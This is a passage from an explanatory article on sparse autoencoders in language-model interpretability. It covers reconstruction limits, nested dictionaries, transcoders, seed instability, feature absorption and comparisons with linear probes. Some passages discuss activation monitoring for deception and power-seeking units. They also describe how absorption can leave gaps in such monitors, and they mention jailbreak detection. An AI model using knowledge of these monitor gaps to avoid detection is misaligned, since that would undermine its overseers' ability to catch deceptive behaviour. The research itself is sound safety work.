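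Gao and colleagues measured how widely the effects of removing an autoencoder unit spread across the possible next tokens. In GPT-2 small, removing a unit affected the equivalent of 10–14% of tokens, compared with 60% for an axis of the residual stream. In autoencoders with more active units per token, units tended to have narrower effects, but simple token patterns explained them less well. The number of active units that makes units easiest to explain may therefore differ from the number that makes their effects narrowest.

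### How much the units leave out

Even a set of readable units could miss much of what the language model does. One can test this by replacing x with the reconstruction x̂ and running the rest of the language model. Doing this in one layer of Pythia-70M raised the model's perplexity from 25 to 40. This is a considerable loss, since perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. For the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues report that their main autoencoder preserved 79% of the benefit of the MLP block, and their largest preserved 94.5%.

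Such percentages depend on the baseline. The GPT-4 autoencoder scores 98.2% when the baseline is setting the whole residual stream to zero, which ruins the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues prefer to measure how much computation it would take to train a language model that predicts equally well. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted only as well as a model trained with 10% of its computation. They add that many randomly sampled unit activations, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic.

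Better reconstruction is also an unreliable goal. An infinitely wide autoencoder with only one active unit per input (k = 1) could reconstruct every possible input perfectly by giving each its own unit. The units would then be extreme prototypes, each representing one whole input instead of a part that many inputs share.

### Nested dictionaries

The size of a dictionary (the set of unit directions) affects what the units mean. Bricken and colleagues found one unit for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 units, three in one of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred units for the word "the" in different contexts. A specific unit can also replace a general one on some inputs. For example, the Arabic unit does not activate on the prefix "al-", but a second Arabic unit does.

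The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose "al-" contains a general direction for Arabic and a perpendicular one for the prefix, each with strength 1. Two units would have a total activation of 2. A single unit pointing halfway between the two directions needs an activation of only 1.41, and the general unit can stay off.

A nested autoencoder, also called a Matryoshka autoencoder after the Russian dolls, counters this by reconstructing the input several times, for example with the first 1,000 units, then with the first 4,000, then with all of them. The loss adds up the errors:

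Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m units. Suppose that the general unit is in the first group and the more specific units are not. If the general unit stays off for "al-", the first group's error is 2. If it turns on, the error is 1. With λ = 0.2, the saving of 1 far outweighs the extra L1 cost of about 0.12. The early units thus have a reason to stay general, while later ones add detail.

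Nested autoencoders are now a standard option. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a nested version of BatchTopK alongside ReLU, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on three open language models, using dictionaries of 16,384 and 65,536 units.

### Transcoders and current uses

An ordinary sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the model, but not how the model computed them. A transcoder has a similar sparse hidden layer, but takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output. Its units therefore stand in for the steps of the block's computation, and their weights show what activates each unit and what it adds to the output.

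*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) uses a related method to connect whole layers. It starts at the end of the language model, where the units have to preserve the model's predictions, then works backwards, training each layer's units to predict those of the layer after it. Unlike a reconstruction loss, which favours whatever makes up a large part of the activation vector, this method favours what matters for the output.

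Published uses are mostly monitoring and steering. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained a TopK autoencoder with k = 64 on activations of GPT-4o and fine-tuned the autoencoder on chat conversations. Its units then served as inputs to classifiers. Under TopK, a unit's activation depends on which other units are stronger, so the study replaced TopK with JumpReLU after training. This lets a monitor compute the units it needs without computing the rest.

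*From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) lists recent work that steers models by changing units to affect when a model refuses a request, how well it learns from examples in the prompt and which knowledge it draws on. It concludes that sparse directions can sometimes be used to control a model's behavior. Templeton and colleagues also found units related to deception, power-seeking and dangerous content, which would be obvious candidates for monitoring. They caution against reading much into the existence of such units, because a model needs to represent lying to understand a story about a liar.

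## Do the features of these sparse autoencoders survive stricter tests?

Finding that a sparse autoencoder unit responds to Arabic script doesn't show that the language model learned or uses such a feature. The unit might reflect patterns already in the text, or belong to one of many equally good ways of dividing up the activations. Since 2024, researchers have tested for these problems with random baselines, repeated training runs, words whose features they already know, and comparisons with simpler methods.

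### Language models with random weights

Bricken and colleagues had already tested a one-layer model with shuffled weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, extended the test to larger models. They trained TopK autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. As a control, they gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so the activations no longer identified the words.

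A language model then wrote explanations for 100 units from each autoencoder. To score an explanation, a language model read passages with certain tokens marked and judged whether those tokens activate the unit. For Pythia-6.9B, scores for the trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the random copies scored lower than the trained ones, as in the one-layer test.

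Random networks may do well because text is already sparse before any network processes it. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z records which few of many possible words or properties are present. A layer with random weights W turns this into Wx = (WD)z. The directions have changed, but the same sparse z describes the output, so an autoencoder can still find it. Nonlinear layers complicate the argument, although Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random nonlinear networks seemed to make word vectors even sparser. They leave open how much each effect contributes.

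A unit that responds to the word "the" in a random network therefore correctly describes that network, but it isn't something the network learned. To look for learned features, Heap and colleagues measured the entropy of each unit's activity, which is how widely the activity is spread over different tokens. A unit that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose from layer to layer, while units in random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. So autoencoders do find something extra in trained models, but the usual score doesn't measure it.

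Heap and colleagues draw a conclusion only about the scores and do not claim that sparse autoencoders fail to find learned features. They cite earlier work on chess games, where autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They suggest that language may be unusual in having sparse structure that already matches human concepts.

### Autoencoders with random parts

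Another test is to keep the trained language model and randomise part of the autoencoder. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) began with artificial data whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each input from about 20 of them. The autoencoders also had 3,200 units, with about 20 active at a time.

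When all features were equally common, the BatchTopK, JumpReLU and nested autoencoders reconstructed about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true directions. For only 3 of the 3,200 features did the BatchTopK autoencoder have a unit with a cosine similarity above 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Here, the best match among 3,200 random units would be about a third.)

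An ordinary TopK autoencoder, trained on the same kind of data, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the other three designs failed even though the data contained enough information. This fits the uniqueness condition described earlier, because any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent. The spark of this dictionary is therefore 101, far more than twice the usual number of active features.

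Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much more common than others, as in real text. TopK found 43% of the features and the other three designs found 7–9%, nearly all among the most frequent. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variance. Frequent features account for most of the variance, so an autoencoder can reconstruct the activations fairly well while missing thousands of rare features.

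The experiments on real activations used a middle layer of the open model Gemma-2-2B and an autoencoder with 73,728 units. Parts of the autoencoder were fixed at random starting values, and the rest was trained. The table gives the share of variance that JumpReLU versions reconstructed with about 160 active units per token.

| Version | What training could change | Variance reconstructed |
|---|---|---|
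| Fully trained | Everything | 85% |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The encoder, and each unit's direction as long as its cosine similarity with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more | 79% |
| Frozen encoder | The decoder and the activation thresholds | 60% |
| Frozen decoder | The encoder | 58% |

In an interpretability test, a language model used a unit's explanation to predict which of 100 passages activate the unit. BatchTopK units scored 0.90 when fully trained and 0.88 with the soft-frozen decoder, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores aren't enough to show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

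The conclusion is sound, but a soft-frozen decoder is much less random than it sounds, because its units can move a long way towards real features. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its random start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that start. By comparison, two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

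The interpretability score also depends only on when a unit is active. The encoder determines this, and it was still trained in both versions with a restricted decoder. When the researchers froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of units scored above 0.7, so learning which inputs activate a unit evidently matters for readability. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of sparse autoencoders.

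### Repeating the training run

If an autoencoder finds features that belong to the language model, a second training run on the same activations should find them again. Early results were encouraging. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) reported in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that their training was robust across two random seeds.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared individual units between runs. Because the order of units is arbitrary, they paired the units of two autoencoders to get the highest average similarity. They counted a unit as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders with about 131,000 units each, trained on a layer of Llama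 3 8B, shared only 30% of their units. Two with about 33,000 units each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's units appeared in no other run.

A similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the test isn't especially strict. Larger dictionaries and more active units per token reduced the overlap between seeds, while longer training increased it. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty shared more units across seeds than TopK autoencoders did. Earlier studies had found that small L1 autoencoders trained on GPT-2 shared over 90% of their units across seeds. TopK was best at finding the true features in the artificial data above, but its units were less repeatable than those of L1 autoencoders on real activations.

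Units that occur in only one run can still be readable. One such unit responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 for predicting which passages activate it. The unit paired with it in the other run responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Shared units had better explanations on average, but any single run is likely to miss some readable units. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the units as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than as a complete list of the model's features.

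Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a partial reply. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 units, and measured how often each unit reappeared with a decoder similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 75%. Most units were near one extreme or the other, reappearing in nearly every run or in almost none. (The higher average doesn't contradict the 30% and 42%, because the language model, the layer and the size of the dictionary were different, and this test ignored the encoder.)

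The stable units also contributed more to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed randomly chosen stable units, then four times as many unstable ones to allow for their lower activity. Removing the unstable units made much less difference, so a researcher who keeps only the stable units loses relatively little of what the autoencoder captures. Explanations of unstable units often mentioned fragments of words, with "substring" appearing in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% for stable units.

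The unstable units still occupy a similar part of the activation space in every run, so they aren't just noise. Suppose one run has three units along the axes of a three-dimensional space, and another has units along (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (0.67, −0.33, 0.67) and (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67), which are also perpendicular to each other. Both sets of units span the same space, but no unit of the first run has a similarity above 0.67 to any unit of the second, so the test finds no matches.

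### Changing the size of the dictionary

A larger autoencoder could contain all the units of a smaller one, plus some for rarer features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding units from a larger autoencoder to a smaller one. If a unit lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacks. If it raises the error, the combined autoencoder is adding the same information twice, and the unit can instead replace similar units in the smaller autoencoder.

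The main experiments used eight autoencoders for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 units. Some units in the larger autoencoders carried information that the smaller ones lacked, which shows that the smaller ones were incomplete. But other units resembled several units of a smaller autoencoder at once, which suggests that they were combinations of those units.

Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A dictionary with one unit for each of three colours and three shapes has six units, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine units, one for each combination, and a blue square then activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary because its description is sparser, even if colour and shape are independent. In the terms used earlier, a larger dictionary can turn a compositional representation into a prototypical one.

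To find such combinations, the researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the decoder directions of the first. It split a unit for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This makes it doubtful that the units are the smallest meaningful parts. But the second autoencoder's parts also depend on its dictionary size and sparsity setting, so there is no more reason to treat them as final. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a definitive set of units exists, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task.

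### A unit for "starts with S" that misses "short"

It's hard to tell whether a unit for "famous person" has responded to everything it should, but a unit for a word's first letter is easier to check. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) asked language models for the first letter of a word and looked for autoencoder units that represent that letter. They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use a weighted sum of all the activations in a layer.

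Some letters had two units. In one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, one unit responded to words beginning with a lower-case "l" and another to words beginning with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, and it does little harm because both units are easy to find.

Another autoencoder for the same model had a unit that seemed to mean "starts with S". It was active for most words beginning with S but not for "short". The probe detected the S in "short", so the information was present in the activations. A unit for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction contained a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the general unit's, but the "short" unit was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount.

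When Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" unit, the model's preference for the letter S dropped more than when they removed any other unit. They then took the S component out of that unit's direction and repeated the test, and removing the unit no longer had a significant effect. The unit's effect on spelling therefore came from its S component. They call this absorption because the specific unit takes over part of the general feature.

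They prove that the sparsity loss encourages it. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and w the direction for the word "short". Both have length 1 and they are perpendicular. The activations are x = s for other words that start with S, and x = s + w for "short". The amount of absorption δ runs from 0 to 1, and the two units work as follows:

a₁ = ReLU((s − δw)·x)

a₂ = ReLU(w·x)

x̂ = a₁s + a₂(w + δs)

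For "short", a₁ = 1 − δ and a₂ = 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)s + w + δs = s + w, which is correct for every δ. The L1 penalty, however, depends on a₁ + a₂ = 2 − δ, so it is lowest at full absorption:

| Word | No absorption (δ = 0) | Full absorption (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "sun" | S unit 1, "short" unit 0, total 1 | S unit 1, "short" unit 0, total 1 |
| "short" | S unit 1, "short" unit 1, total 2 | S unit 0, "short" unit 1, total 1 |

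If "short" makes up a share p of the inputs, full absorption lowers the average penalty by λp without worsening reconstruction. In the proof, the decoder direction w + δs can get longer as δ increases, which most training methods prevent. With a fixed length, absorption still lowers the loss, though by less, as in the earlier example of the Arabic prefix "al-".

The autoencoder recovered all four features in artificial data when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another. A weaker form appeared even when the rarer feature occurred with the more common one 95% of the time. The common feature's unit then had an activation of 0.67 when both features were present and 1.00 when the common feature was alone.

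Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser autoencoders. TopK doesn't prevent it, since using one unit for "short" instead of two leaves room for another unit to be active. The measured rates are probably too low, because the researchers counted a case only if the general units were completely inactive and a single other unit had by far the largest effect.

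Absorption is a serious problem for monitoring. The S unit's strongest activations all look right and don't show that it misses "short". Similarly, a unit for deceptive text might not activate on a kind of deception that has its own unit. Researchers can find such gaps in a letter unit by checking it against the spelling of every word, but they have no comparable list for deception.

Measuring absorption has become a standard test. The original method removes units, but this stops working in later layers because the model has by then copied the letter to another position. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, instead measures how much each unit contributes along the probe's direction, which also works in later layers. New designs still have to address absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) builds a hierarchy into the autoencoder and uses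 the first-letter test to check for absorption and splitting. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

### Changing one attribute and sparing the others

The strongest claim about a unit is that changing it changes only one factor. For language models, the usual test is RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024 and which SAEBench also uses. The model represents several facts about Paris, such as its country and its language. The experimenter encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo", replaces the values of some units for Paris with their values for Tokyo, and decodes the result. If the replaced units represent the country and nothing else, the model should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language.

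The score averages how often the chosen attribute changes and how often the others stay the same. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it fails completely on the first part and succeeds completely on the second. An edit that replaces everything should also score about 0.5, so the interesting range is from about 0.5 to 1.

In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, fully trained BatchTopK autoencoders scored 0.72–0.74 with 160 or more active units. The soft-frozen versions did as well or better, reaching 0.78. Completely frozen decoders scored 0.57–0.62, and a frozen encoder scored 0.63. Korznikov and colleagues take the frozen versions' scores as evidence that a good result doesn't require learned features. But learning the directions does help, since the completely frozen decoders lose roughly half or more of the trained autoencoders' advantage over 0.5.

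The test shows that some group of units carries the country separately from the language, much as the earlier experiments with faces separated groups of units for identity and expression. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that single units are disentangled, because the test uses labelled examples to choose which units to replace and can choose many units for one attribute.

### Competing with simple classifiers

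If the units correspond to real concepts, a classifier that uses a few of them should need less data and make fewer mistakes than one that uses raw activations. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this in conditions that make it hard to train a good classifier. Classifiers based on autoencoder units sometimes performed better on individual data sets, but adding them to a combination of other methods didn't consistently improve its results.

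In a separate post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers describe these results as substantially more negative than their earlier ones. They add that newer autoencoders reconstruct activations better, but that lower reconstruction error may not be a good guide to how useful the units are.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that one of the top units for deciding whether a historical figure is male responded to references to women, which makes sense as evidence against "male". Other units had wrong explanations, or predicted the label without any sensible connection to it. Units like these can reveal a faulty data set, but the researchers got similar results by looking at the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary classifier. They note that the autoencoder still has the practical advantage of ready-made explanations, and that it separates influences that a single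 classifier would combine.

Korznikov and colleagues classified texts using only the best single unit of each autoencoder. In one comparison, an autoencoder with random decoder directions was 70% accurate, the same as the fully trained one. They argue that among tens of thousands of units, some will match almost any concept by chance. The encoder had still learned when to activate each unit, so the result isn't due purely to chance, but it shows that good classification doesn't depend on finding the right directions.

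In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar comparison on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. They were interested in prompts unlike those in the training data, specifically new kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), according to *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on their work. A classifier based on a few readable units did worse than a linear probe, which also took little compute, although the researchers had expected the classifier to rely less on accidental patterns. Partly because of this result, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders for the time being.

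Results for steering are similar. Korznikov and colleagues cite AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, among the studies in which sparse autoencoders underperform on practical tasks. A unit that can push a model towards a topic, as in the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, is therefore not necessarily the best tool for doing so.

These comparisons test usefulness more than truth. An autoencoder computes its units from the same activations that the probe receives, so it can't add information, only present it in a form that makes learning easier. That advantage may disappear with enough labelled examples. The comparisons also favour the probe because they use tasks where someone already knows what to look for. An audit for unknown problems has no labels for training a probe. This is the main argument for continuing work on sparse autoencoders, which Kantamneni and colleagues accept may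 be useful for tasks they didn't test. But the argument still needs evidence from audits in which autoencoders find problems that simpler methods miss.

### Is the objective wrong, or the idea?

Poor results could mean that language models have no discrete features, or that they have features the autoencoder fails to find. The experiments on artificial data separate these possibilities, because the features are built into the data. In the absorption experiment, the features were perpendicular, rarely active and few, yet the autoencoder merged two of them because this lowered its loss. In the experiment with 3,200 features, TopK found the features, but three other designs missed nearly all of them. Both are failures of the training method, and better objectives might correct them.

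The success of linear probes even gives some support to the idea of features. If a weighted sum of activations detects harmful intent on new kinds of prompts, the model apparently represents something close to harmful intent along one direction. An autoencoder that does worse than the probe has failed to isolate that direction. However, a probe shows only that the information is there, not that the model uses the direction.

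Other results count against the assumption that every feature is a single direction. Leask and colleagues describe earlier work on GPT-2 in which the activations of a group of units form a circle representing the days of the week. A circle needs at least two dimensions and has no natural axes, so one training run might divide it among seven units, one for each day, while another might use fewer units that each cover several days. Both descriptions would be correct, and more training would not make the runs produce the same one.

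Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this kind of ambiguity in artificial data, where many features shared a low-dimensional space. The autoencoders found the right space in every run but not the individual features. For such features, it makes more sense to interpret the units as a group and to check whether different runs find the same space instead of the same units.
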